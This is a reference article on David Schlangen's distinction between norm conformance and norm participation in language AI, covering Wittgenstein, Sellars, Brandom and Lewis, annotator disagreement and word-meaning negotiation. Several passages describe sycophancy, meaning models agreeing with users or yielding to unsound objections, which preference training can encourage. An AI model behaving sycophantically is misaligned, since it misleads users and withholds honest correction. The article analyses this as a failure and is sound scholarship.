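# Norm conformance and norm participation in language-generating AI systems

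## Following a linguistic norm and taking part in it

A speaker, human or artificial, conforms to a linguistic norm when its output agrees with correct usage, whatever produces that output. It participates in the norm when it can also give the norm as a reason, challenge it, revise it with other speakers, and answer for what it said. The computational linguist David Schlangen introduced the terms "norm conformance" and "norm participation" in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), where he argued that the language systems of that year were capable only of conformance.

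An ordinary disagreement between two birdwatchers shows the difference. One says a bird is a hairy woodpecker. The other agrees that it is a woodpecker but thinks it is a downy woodpecker, because its beak is rather short. The first objects that some hairy woodpeckers have beaks that short, then grants that this bird looks small overall, and one of them proposes asking Mary. Schlangen used this exchange on a slide for a workshop talk about the paper in September 2022. It is a good choice because, even in a minute of uneventful talk with no misunderstanding, one speaker corrects the other, gives a reason, faces an objection and wins a partial concession.

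A regularity is a pattern in how people use an expression. Birdwatchers in some county may call most small black-and-white woodpeckers "downy", but that pattern alone does not make any use right or wrong. A linguistic norm is a standard for how speakers ought to use an expression, and uses that violate it are mistakes. The beak matters in the exchange because both speakers treat it as relevant to which name is correct. If the second speaker had answered only that most people around here say "downy", the first could fairly have replied that most people around here are wrong. Frequency can be evidence about a norm, and for the pronunciation of a word it may be nearly all the evidence there is, but speakers can argue about what it is evidence for.

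Schlangen defines norm conformance as acting in accordance with a set of norms, such as those implicit in a collection of labelled examples. Norm participation means treating norms as "possible reasons for acting, which can be offered, requested, and challenged". Participation requires the speaker to be oriented towards the standard, and getting a word right very often is not enough. This orientation shows when someone objects. Objections can take two forms, and the birdwatchers deal with both in four sentences. A listener can doubt that the conditions for using the word hold in this case (is the beak really short?) or doubt the norm itself (who says that a short beak settles it?).

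The definition requires speakers to be able to cite their beliefs and intentions as reasons afterwards, but not to think through the norm before speaking. Schlangen notes that the account is a rational reconstruction and that actual comprehension may take shortcuts. This keeps the distinction from depending on hidden mechanisms. However, a speaker can give a good reason that played no part in the choice of words, as people often do and software can too.

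### What Schlangen was arguing against

The paper contributed to a debate about "grounding", which in research on language technology usually means connecting words to the things they are about. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a model with access only to linguistic form cannot learn how form connects to meaning. Other researchers had a more favorable view of text-only models but still thought them deficient without other kinds of data. Schlangen thought the various proposals shared one remedy, which was to add images or video and leave the way the model learns largely unchanged.

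In Schlangen's opening example, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI fluently described the colour green. When the user then held two objects up to the screen and asked which was green, the model gave the same description. Schlangen calls the test profoundly unfair, since the model could not see the objects. A camera would fix that failure, but he argues that two things would still be missing.

Words connect to other words and to actions as well as to scenes. Whoever calls a bird a woodpecker, for example, ought also to accept that it is an animal. All of these connections are normative. A speaker who breaks one invites correction, and other speakers may dispute whether the connection deserves any authority. A camera gives a model more regularities to pick up, as Schlangen argues for systems that caption images, but these do not give it a standard that it can defend or question. On this view, speakers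 ground language as a community, by using it and holding each other to that use.

### Wittgenstein, Sellars, Brandom and Lewis

The gap between a pattern and a standard is an old philosophical problem, best known from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. If someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and the rule is "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 is a correct continuation and 13, 19, 20 is not. But any finite run of numbers fits many rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the version that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982. In this version, a person has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quaddition", an operation that agrees with addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations, so nothing in those sums establishes that the right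 answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact fixes what anyone means, and philosophers have been replying for four decades. This section needs only the narrower point that a record of what people have done does not by itself determine what would be correct next. Schlangen ends the slides with the same kind of number series. One measures accuracy by having the system produce more numbers and counting how many are right, while correctness in this case lies in being able to state the rule. That would be too demanding as a general standard, because most competent speakers cannot state the rules for most of their words. Schlangen seems to accept this. He answers the worry that the view is overly rationalistic with Wittgenstein's remark that justifications run out at some point, after which one can only say that this is what one does. Participation therefore has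 to mean giving reasons only up to a point.

Wilfrid Sellars drew the contrast closest to Schlangen's in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), where he separated behaviour that merely accords with a rule from behaviour that occurs because of the rule. A toddler who pushes chess pieces around may happen to make three legal moves in a row without playing chess. Sellars also saw that if following a rule always meant consulting it first, a child would need one language in which to read the rules of another, and so on without end. He answered that people who already know the rules shape the learner's behaviour, so that the learner acts as the rules require, and does so because of the rules, before being able to think about them. People who know the norms of a language also shape the behaviour of language models, which makes it harder to judge quickly whether the models merely accord with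 those norms. For Sellars, though, the child eventually becomes able to cite the rules and train others.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom built on Sellars to describe what speakers do when they take part in a linguistic practice. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, which makes them answerable for the claim and for what follows from it. The speaker also needs entitlement, which means having good reason for the claim. Listeners keep score by tracking each speaker's commitments and which of them the speaker is entitled to, and they update the score with each new remark. The birdwatcher who says "downy" takes on the commitment that the bird is not a hairy woodpecker and offers the short beak as entitlement. The objection that hairy woodpeckers can have short beaks challenges the entitlement and leaves the commitment in place but, for the moment, without support.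 One of Brandom's examples is a parrot that reliably squawks "red" at red things. It responds to them as well as many people do, but it does not grasp what follows from saying that something is red or what would count against it.

David Lewis gave a simpler account of the same subject in *Convention* (1969), and Schlangen had to explain why it was inadequate. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. Almost everyone conforms to it and expects others to conform. People's preferences roughly agree, and almost everyone wants any further person to conform so long as the rest do. Some alternative, such as driving on the left, would have worked as well if most people had adopted it. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

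Lewis's definition of convention does not include the word "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor object that conventions concern how people should behave as well as how they do. Lewis had anticipated this objection. *Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms* (Valković, 2018) explains that he regarded conventions as a kind of norm. On his account, a person has one presumptive reason to conform because it serves their own preferences, and another because it serves the preferences of other people, who reasonably expect it. People also tend to think badly of someone they see break a convention. Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms, since rational agents could keep up a Lewisian convention without ever regarding it as binding. Valković sides with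 Lewis and finds it unclear what kind of "ought" there could be besides the rational and the moral.

Schlangen tentatively sides with the critics. He writes in the slides that Lewis's formulation does not seem to capture the right type of force, and asks whether this is more than coordination. The woodpecker exchange supports him up to a point. The two birdwatchers have already coordinated, because each knows which bird the other means, but they still argue about its name. A defender of Lewis can answer that the correction protects coordination later, when one of them looks the bird up or reports it to a third person. That answer seems good for most words, and Schlangen has not yet rebutted it.

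This dispute is part of a wider one about whether meaning obliges speakers to use words correctly. Nearly all philosophers accept that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others, but they disagree about whether an obligation follows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists substantial literatures on both sides. Schlangen's account sides with those who say it does, and he bases the distinction between conformance and participation on that view. The distinction could still hold even if meaning alone obliges nobody to do anything, because people would still correct each other, ask for reasons and concede, and a machine could still succeed or fail at doing the same.

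Schlangen answers "Maybe" to the question of whether this is just the old contrast between conforming to a rule and following one. He thinks a norm carries an additional force and can remain implicit, but says this point needs working out. He does claim to add a focus on the interactive process. Philosophers, he says, have by and large not looked into the exact methods people use to create, enforce and adapt norms in dialogue.

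The paper draws on work by linguists and psychologists. It cites a 1986 study by Roberta Golinkoff in which about half of all attempts to communicate by children between a year and eighteen months old led to repair, the general term for moves that deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schlangen interprets such an episode as a child trying out a norm and an adult recognising the attempt and demonstrating how to follow the norm. Adults continue this process with each other when they agree on a temporary name for something or argue about what a word means. Researchers can find traces of this kind of participation in transcripts.

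### How a language model is made

A language model learns its words differently. Developers first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss at that position is −log *p*, and training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting base model treats an instruction as text to continue, not as a request. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which pair an instruction with a good response. Early systems used about 13,000 demonstrations, and modern ones often use millions, some of them machine-written. Next, people compare several responses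 to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that this network scores highly more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers use human preferences because qualities such as politeness or tone are hard to specify as a single correct response.

Developers now vary the later stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete recipe. Initial training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens is followed by demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which includes rewards for results a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning when they use such rewards to train models for reasoning and agent work.

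In training, norms appear as patterns in text or as scores. A person may have a good reason for preferring one response to another, but the comparison records only the preference. A model may still learn the moves of participation, because the text includes many exchanges in which people correct each other and argue about words. Schlangen suspected that no system could learn such interaction from observational data, but he offered this only as a hunch, and reinforcement learning is not purely observational because it rewards the model's own attempts. Experiments on current systems are therefore needed to test whether they can learn it.

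*From Tokens To Agents* points out that preference training also encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Such experiments must allow for this, because a sycophantic system accepts unsound corrections as well as sound ones.

### Five tests of participation

Participation is easier to look for if it is divided into parts. The five tests below are this reference's own way of organizing the literature, and neither Schlangen nor Brandom lists them this way.

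1. Giving reasons: a speaker who calls a bird a downy woodpecker can point to the short beak when someone asks why.
2. Raising challenges: when a friend calls a spider an insect, the speaker objects that insects have six legs.
3. Revising on good grounds: a speaker stops calling a whale a fish on learning that whales breathe air and suckle their young, but would not have stopped just because a listener sounded annoyed.
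4. Keeping to the revision: two colleagues agree in the morning that "urgent" will mean "today", and both still use it that way in the afternoon.
5. Answering for what was said: a shop assistant who called a coat waterproof has to take back the claim, and perhaps the coat, when it lets in the rain.

The first four tests concern what a system can do. An experimenter can run them by talking to the system, provided the conversation includes bad objections as well as good ones and lasts long enough that the system could slip back after agreeing to a change. A system may well pass one test and fail another.

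The fifth concerns a system's social position, which depends on how people and institutions treat it. For Schlangen, having a commitment means being able to suffer consequences, from correction to punishment, for something like a false statement. He thought that the seller of a language-producing product takes on its commitments, though philosophers disagree about whether a model could hold any of its own. He also distinguished ability from social position when he imagined a perfect "dialectic transformer", a model trained to argue about words as people do. He wrote that such a system would be better at playing the game of making meaning, but he treated whether people should let it play as a separate question.

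## Image captioning and the limits of accuracy

Schlangen explains the distinction with an example. A speaker faces a friend, looks past the friend's shoulder and says "There is a tiger." If someone asks why the speaker said that, the natural answer is that there is a tiger. But the speaker may be wrong. In one version, the animal is Tibby, an oversized tabby cat who can briefly pass for a small tiger. Since no tiger was there, a tiger's presence cannot explain what the speaker said. The speaker said it because they mistook Tibby for a tiger and so believed one was there. An explanation that also covers mistakes must therefore include what the speaker believed about the scene.

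An image captioning system takes a photograph and produces a sentence about it. Developers train it on photographs that people have already described, typically with the same loss as a language model. The only difference is that the system computes the probability of each next word from the picture as well as from the preceding words. Schlangen sums up what this training achieves in his schema (1), where the blank stands for a connection whose force is still open:

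(1) When you see visual features of this kind, you ___ say "there is a tiger".

This is too strong as a description of people, who can react to the sight of a tiger in many other ways. Schlangen thinks it describes a captioning system fairly well. To the extent that the system's captions match the human ones, it conforms to the norm in (1). For people he replaces (1) with three steps and fills each blank with "ought":

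- (2a) Someone who sees visual features of this kind ought to believe that there is a tiger.
- (2b) Someone who believes this ought also to believe that there is a mammal, a four-legged animal and a living thing.
- (2c) Someone who believes this, and wants to inform a listener in English, ought to say "there is a tiger".

The slides illustrate (2b) with a sculpture. A visitor says "There is a tiger", and the owner replies that it is a new copy of a work by Barye, a sculptor of animals. A caption reading "there is a tiger" might match the human description of that photograph. But a visitor who believed it would expect the tiger to breathe, and would have to give up several beliefs on learning that it is an artefact. Schlangen thinks speakers should know some true inferences about tigers, but not all of them. Which ones they should know can change over time, and people's expectations differ.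 This is one of his reasons for thinking that speakers have to work out with each other which ones these are.

Because each step is an "ought", a listener can dispute either its conditions or its authority, as in the woodpecker exchange. In Schlangen's example of a dispute about conditions, a listener who thinks the animal is a leopard explains that tigers and leopards look similar, but tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. This corrects the step from features to belief. A listener who points out that the speaker has pronounced "tiger" the German way corrects the step from belief to utterance. Such corrections only make sense for near misses. "It's not a tiger, it's a gazelle" sounds odd, and "it's a refrigerator" is hardly intelligible as a correction, because no plausible change of belief leads from one to the other.

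Schlangen holds that every use of a word carries an implicit claim that people ought to talk this way and that the word draws the right distinctions. Hardly anyone would dispute the authority of the norm for "tiger", but a gardener may agree that a plant came up where nobody sowed it and still deny that this makes it a weed.

A captioning system of the kind Schlangen had in mind stops after producing its sentence, so it cannot respond to either objection. In 2022 he listed three faults in such systems: they treat the norms in their training data as having absolute authority, they cannot state their criteria, and they cannot commit themselves to anything. The second fault no longer applies to the assistants of 2026 that accept photographs. If a user objects that the coat has spots, such an assistant can answer with the criteria for telling the two cats apart. Experiments would have to establish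 how it responds to a bad objection. The first fault, however, lies in the training objective, and a conversational interface does not remove it.

### What accuracy and cross-entropy reward

"Weed" is Schlangen's own example of a category without an authoritative taxonomy. Suppose that 100 gardeners look at the same plant and 60 of them call it a weed. A model sees the plant and answers "weed" with probability *q*. Its expected accuracy, which is the share of gardeners whose answer it matches, is

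0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*.

This rises steadily with *q*, so the best policy is to say "weed" every time, which is right 60% of the time. No model that sees only the plant can do better. A model that reproduced the gardeners' disagreement by saying "weed" in 60% of its answers would be less accurate, at 52%.

Cross-entropy, the average of the −log loss over the data, behaves differently. With logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits, it is

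−0.6 log₂ *q* − 0.4 log₂(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), and hence *q* = 0.6. The model's cross-entropy is therefore lowest, at about 0.97 bits, when its probabilities equal the gardeners' proportions. Matching the data's proportions is best in general because cross-entropy is the sum of the data's entropy, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the model's distribution is the same as the data's. A model that put 99% on "weed" would have the same 60% accuracy as the best model, but a cross-entropy of about 2.67 bits.

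Cross-entropy is the better score for a contested word. But suppose the gardeners learn that a rare butterfly feeds on the plant, and a year later only 30 of the 100 call it a weed, while the developers have not retrained the model.

| | 60 of 100 say "weed" | 30 of 100 say "weed" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "weed" | 60% | 30% |
| Best achievable accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Cross-entropy of a model fixed at 60/40 | 0.97 bits | 1.15 bits |
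| Best achievable cross-entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.88 bits |

The developers can collect new answers and retrain the model, and both scores will recover. But the scores would be the same if a seed company's advertising had changed the gardeners' vocabulary, because they compare the model's answers with the gardeners' and don't measure why the gardeners gave theirs. The butterfly is a reason to stop calling the plant a weed, but the advertising may not be, and a gardener who took part in the discussion could have accepted the first and resisted the second. The model's own verdict is not counted among the hundred, and retraining gives it the outcome of a discussion in which it had no say.

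The 60% ceiling assumes that the model is given only the plant. If the model is also told which gardener is asking, and each gardener always gives the same answer for the same plant, it could in principle reach 100% accuracy and a cross-entropy of zero. Researchers have started to build models of this kind in response to a long argument about how to treat people who disagree.

### Annotators and the gold label

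Most systems that classify text or images learn from labels that paid annotators attach to each example. Developers call the label they treat as correct the "gold" label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces this practice to early language technology, when experts annotated narrow tasks assumed to have one right answer, and disagreement counted as error. Crowdsourcing later brought in many more annotators and much more disagreement, but developers usually still chose the gold label by majority vote.

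When a majority vote turns 60 "weed" labels out of 100 into the single label "weed", the target becomes 100% "weed", and a model gets the lowest cross-entropy loss by being certain of it. Cross-entropy then encourages the same behaviour as accuracy. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that restoring the annotators' proportions is a "one-line change" in existing software, and attributes the dominance of majority voting to annotation platforms built around single labels. It adds that a single label favours whoever is best represented among the annotators.

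Critics have attacked the gold label for over a decade. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) proposed measuring the range of reasonable interpretations by the spread of a crowd's answers. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that people's disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another often persist when researchers collect more ratings or vary the amount of context. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile et al., 2021) called for a "perspectivist" approach. The weak form of this approach gathers many people's labels but may still reduce them to one by voting. Schlangen cites the last two papers as evidence that language researchers were coming to see the gold label as a myth.

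Barbara Plank gave the phenomenon its current name in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which covers real disagreement, subjectivity and cases with more than one plausible answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) distinguishes two reasons a task may lack a single truth. The task may be underspecified, or reasonable people may understand it fully and still disagree. Clearer instructions can help only in the first case. The old practice has nevertheless survived, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 to explain how annotation keeps producing what they call a "consensus trap".

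It also persists in the training of chat assistants. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public collections of human preferences between responses either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' judgments into one. They cite an analysis of two such collections in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

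*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether annotators disagree less when they judge a sentence against a photograph instead of a short text, which leaves more out. Five people read 225 pairs of sentences, the first of each taken from a photograph's caption, and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The same five people then judged the second sentence against the photograph itself. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85, with no clear change on average. People who disagreed were also fairly confident, averaging well above 4 on a six-point scale. The items were ones that earlier annotators had considered neutral, where a picture has the most room to change the answer, so the proportions may not hold for other material. Still, the result supports Schlangen's claim that more perceptual data does not by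 itself settle which words are right.

The explanations in the same study reveal more than the labels. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one person who judged an item first as text and then as a picture. In 157 pairs, the person kept the label but changed the reason for it, a change that a dataset of labels would not record.

### Training on disagreement

Several recent experiments train models on the spread of answers, and their results agree well with the arithmetic of the weed example. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the sentence task, using items that 100 people had each labelled. The model had to state a percentage for each label. Before training, its top answer matched the majority 60.3% of the time, and the distance between its percentages and the annotators' proportions was 0.375,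 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Rewarding the majority label, which is the usual method, raised accuracy to 69.9% but increased the distance to 0.477. Rewarding closeness to the annotators' proportions, with extra weight on contested items, raised accuracy to 76.8% and reduced the distance to 0.181. In this experiment, the usual reward made the model more confident than the annotators and was less effective than the alternative at training it to predict the majority.

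Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied how severe people find bullying comments on Instagram. Five annotators judged each comment, and all five agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of them. The best five of eleven systems scored between 0.68 and 0.70 at predicting the majority label, on a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight. A single annotator, scored against the majority of the other four, reached 0.53. The comparison is not quite fair, since the researchers scored the systems against all five annotators, but it shows that a system can match the majority label better than individual annotators do.

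Systems with similar scores differed widely in how well they reproduced the split among annotators. Bisharat and colleagues measured the error with the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between predicted and actual proportions. A system trained on majority labels had an error of 0.294. Dividing its raw output scores by a single number, which made it less confident on every comment, reduced the error to 0.182. A small correction fitted to the annotators' proportions reduced it to 0.144, and also training the system on those proportions reduced it to 0.137. The lowest error any system could have achieved with five annotators per comment was 0.069. Lowering the system's confidence therefore accounted for about half of the possible improvement, and it required no information about which comments people disagree on.

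In a further test on irony, a model that predicted the spread of answers matched both men's and women's judgments better than a majority-trained model did, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. Bisharat and colleagues explain that one shared model gives one distribution per comment, so it cannot represent which group is right. Similarly, in the weed example, a model that predicts a 60/40 split describes the gardeners' opinions accurately without judging whether the plant is a weed.

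Predicting each annotator separately avoids relying on a single shared distribution. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which fifteen teams predicted the spread of labels, the choices of individual annotators, or both. The three best teams predicted the individuals first and derived the spread from them. Predicting individuals remains difficult. On a collection of ironic posts with 506 annotators, the winning system got 29% of individual judgments wrong, compared with 32% for a baseline that always guessed the most frequent label. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well the systems would predict annotators they had not seen.

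The organisers also replaced cross-entropy with distances that are zero for a perfect match. In the weed example, a perfect prediction still has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, which is awkward for a leaderboard. The new scores are easier to read, but they still measure distance from people's recorded answers.

Two of the competition's datasets included the annotators' written explanations, which consistently improved the predictions. This comes closer to participation than anything else in this line of work, because the data include reasons. But the systems used those reasons as evidence about the annotator. If a gardener writes that a plant chokes her lettuces, the system gets better at predicting whether she will call the next plant a weed, without having to assess whether choking lettuces is a good reason to call it one.

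More capable models have not always been better at predicting human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason through rewards for checkable answers. On items where people were sharply divided, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of matched comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself was not the problem. In a sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models mostly treated the guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, 2026) found that the largest models in two multimodal families did best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. None of these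 experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about training objectives than about the limits of current systems.

Xu and colleagues suggest a different way to preserve disagreement. A court has to issue one binding ruling, but it can also publish dissenting opinions, which later courts can draw on. An AI system could likewise give one answer and document the case against it. A dissent is more useful here than a vote count such as "60 to 40" because it preserves the minority's reasons, which others can take up again.

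### Would perfect accuracy be enough?

Schlangen raised the objection that if a system became accurate enough, nobody would need to correct it, and conformance would be indistinguishable from participation. In 2022 he replied that this presupposes a single set of correct norms, which the training data contain. He thought this unlikely outside the few domains with an authoritative taxonomy, such as biology, at least as outsiders imagine it. In the slides he added that even a perfect score would measure only agreement with what one dataset happens to encode.

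Schlangen returns to the objection in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025), a talk arguing that chatbots cannot assert anything because they are not persons. He considers a proposal to raise accuracy to 95% or more, so that challenges become unnecessary. He answers that this works only for trivia, because knowledge in most domains is not like trivia, and that the connection between the output and the truth would still be only probabilistic.

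The point about trivia is the better of the two. Human eyesight and memory offer no guarantees either, as Tibby shows, and Schlangen's own account requires speakers to be capable of mistakes. An accuracy figure leaves out what matters, which is how a speaker responds to a mistake. At 95% accuracy, one answer in twenty is still wrong, and somebody has to notice it, object and get it withdrawn.

The 2022 reply also has a gap, because it works against a model that learns one label per plant but not against one that predicts each gardener's verdict, which does not presuppose a single set of norms. Even if such a model's predictions were always right, it would still have to call the plant something when a gardener asked. If it always gave the majority's answer, it would score 60% again. If it chose at random in proportion to the gardeners' views, it would give conflicting answers in 48% of pairs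 of conversations, even though its predictions had not changed. If it told each gardener what that gardener already thinks, it would score 100%, but this would be perfect sycophancy, since no gardener would ever hear an objection. The difference from participation would show when two gardeners who disagreed asked together, because no answer could match both.

So perfect accuracy would not make the two indistinguishable, at least for words like "weed". The objection is stronger for "tiger", since people rarely dispute the word and a system that always got it right would seldom be challenged. As a practical alternative to accuracy, Schlangen recommends benchmarks that systematically test whole conceptual domains. A system that said "tiger" would also have to deal with leopards, stripes, mammals and presumably sculptures. Such a benchmark would expose a system that had learned only schema (1).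 But a benchmark that marks answers against a key still measures accuracy, only over a larger set of questions.

### Disputes in the training text

A more serious objection is that a language model's training text includes arguments about words, such as the long disputes on gardening forums over whether dandelions are weeds. A model that predicts this text well has to predict the arguments too, so it may learn how participants argue from the same objective that was supposed to rule out participation.

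The mathematics supports this objection. In the weed example, the model's only input was the plant. A language model's input also includes the conversation so far, and its loss is lowest when its predictions match what people say next in each context. Suppose that in recorded disputes people withdraw the word "weed" 50% of the time after hearing a relevant fact about the plant, but only 10% of the time after an insult, and that the two situations are equally common. A model that ignored the difference would predict a withdrawal 30% of the time in both, with an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that distinguished the two situations would have an average loss of 0.73 bits. These figures are invented, but wherever people respond differently to good and bad objections, learning the difference lowers a model's training loss.

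One point in Schlangen's favour is that the model still learns a regularity in how people actually respond to objections. If the people in the record tend to give in to whoever is rudest, a model that also gives in to rudeness will have the lowest loss. The gap between a pattern and a standard therefore reappears in the arguments about words. This is less damaging than it sounds, because children also learn to argue from people who argue badly, and Sellars's account of learning allows behaviour shaped by others to become an understanding of the rules later.

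The other is that the model is only an onlooker. It predicts both sides of a dispute between other people, and nobody in the transcript objects to anything the model has said. In Golinkoff's study, by contrast, adults responded to the infants' own attempts. The difference fits Schlangen's hunch that observational data cannot teach a system to argue about words, but he offered no argument for it, and the point about facts and insults gives some reason to doubt it.

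The hunch is still useful as a prediction. If it is correct, a model trained only on recorded text may produce convincing imitations of a dispute, but it should fail when a live partner challenges its words, for example by yielding to bad objections or losing track of a change it has agreed to. Training the model through live exchanges should then improve how it handles such challenges in a way that more text does not. Current assistants alone cannot settle the question, because developers have trained them both on text and by reinforcement learning, in some cases with rewards for success in interaction. If an assistant argued well about weeds, the skill might come from either kind of training. The cleanest test would compare a base model with its later versions on the same disputes.

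## How people dispute the meaning of a word, and how models handle such disputes

Comparing how models handle disputes about words requires knowing how people handle them. In one dispute on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, a user wrote that true waffles are crisp on the outside, fluffy on the inside and at least twice as high as a pancake. A second user quoted a dictionary that defines a waffle as a crisp cake of batter baked in a waffle iron, pointed out that it mentions neither fluffiness nor height, and asked which definition they should use. The first user admitted adding the height for dramatic effect, but insisted that the waffles at the restaurant chain Waffle House are not crisp and so do not fit the definition. The second user replied that Waffle House may simply undercook its waffles, which would still be waffles.

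Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025), in *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, include this exchange as an example of word meaning negotiation, a stretch of conversation in which speakers clarify or dispute what a word means or should mean. It has three parts:

- The trigger is the use of a word that causes the trouble, here "waffles" in the opening claim.
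- The indicator is the utterance that questions or challenges the word's meaning, here the question about which definition to go by.
- The negotiation consists of the turns in which the speakers deal with the problem, here the concession about height, the insistence on crispness and the reply about undercooking.

Trouble with hearing a word, or with knowing which object a speaker has in mind, does not count.

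Even this argument about breakfast includes three of the five marks of participation. One user raises a challenge and gives a reason, and the other drops one condition and defends another. The excerpt ends too early to show whether either user kept to the revision.

### Non-understanding and disagreement

Jenny Myrendal, a communication researcher at the University of Gothenburg, studied such exchanges on Swedish discussion forums and found that they start either because people disagree about what a word should cover, as in the waffle dispute, or because someone does not understand a word. An example of the second kind is a recorded American phone call in which a speaker said they were very liberal and hardly ever voted for a winner. The listener asked what they meant by "liberal", was told it meant a fairly left-wing Democrat, and then had to ask how Democrats differ from Republicans.

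The listener in the phone call is being taught and has no view of their own to defend. Disagreement is better evidence of participation, because both speakers already know the word and still treat its standard as open to argument. A request for clarification can also turn into a disagreement. *What do you mean by negotiation?* (Noble, Viloria and colleagues, 2021) describes a Twitter exchange in which a user bets that the footballer Lionel Messi has fewer than five long-range goals. Another user asks for a definition of "long range", since Messi would do well if it meant any shot from outside the penalty box. The first replies that long range is long range and that outside the box is not. The other then challenges the authority of the norm by asking "says who?"

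People often argue about what a word means because something else depends on the answer. *Not Just Semantics* (Larsson and Myrendal, 2024) describes a Swedish forum discussion about whether piercing a young child's ears is child abuse. One participant calls it abuse because the child suffers unnecessary pain they have not asked for, and another denies that it is abuse. Whoever gets their definition accepted has nearly won the moral argument. Such disputes are therefore a hard test for a sycophantic model, which could concede a moral question while appearing only to accept a definition.

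### What each move does to the meaning

*Dialogue Acts and Updates for Semantic Coordination* (2017), by Staffan Larsson and Myrendal, formalises three of the moves Myrendal had found. A speaker can offer a partial definition, as when someone explains "sexism" as treating people differently because of their gender. A speaker can also draw a definition from the case under discussion. This definition can be negative, as when one forum user accused a breastfeeding woman of "boozing" and another replied that two glasses of wine is not boozing.

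Exemplification names something the word covers, such as full-cream milk for "full fat", or something it does not. Contrast compares the word with one that fits better. For example, a forum user asked about "flirting" with a married person. When it emerged that the admirer had been sending flowers to her workplace, someone objected that this was courtship. Parents also use contrast with small children. In an example Larsson and Myrendal take from language acquisition research, a child says "birdie" and her mother answers that it is a seal.

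Myrendal also identified metalinguistic objections, in which a speaker rejects a word or its implied meaning. According to NeWMe, the Gothenburg-led research group that studies negotiations over word meaning, these negotiations usually begin with such an objection or a request for clarification. The 2017 paper does not formalise metalinguistic objections.

In an invented example of these moves, two gardeners who share a plot start with the view that a weed is any plant nobody sowed. In the notation, δ⁺ adds to a definition, ε⁺ adds an example and ε⁻ adds a counterexample.

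| Move | What one gardener says | Update, if the other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial definition | A weed also crowds out other plants. | δ⁺(weed, crowds out others) |
| Exemplification | Horsetail is a weed, even in an empty corner. | ε⁺(weed, horsetail) |
| Contrast | That cowslip isn't a weed, it's a wildflower. | ε⁻(weed, cowslip) and ε⁺(wildflower, cowslip) |
| Metalinguistic objection | That's not what "weed" means. | None yet, but the meaning is now open to discussion |

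Larsson and Myrendal represent a word's meaning as a definition and a list of examples, and the word applies to anything that fits either. Adding a condition therefore narrows the definition, while adding an example widens the meaning. If gardeners add the condition that a weed must crowd out other plants, a self-sown poppy that crowds out nothing is no longer a weed. The horsetail in the empty corner crowds out nothing either, but it is still a weed because the gardeners have listed it as an example. The poppy would also have remained a weed if they had already listed it.

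The paper does not define the negative operations in detail, and the example shows why they are difficult. If the gardeners added "not a cowslip" to the list of things that count as weeds, a bicycle would be a weed. Contrast needs a negative operation, so the detailed version covers only half of it.

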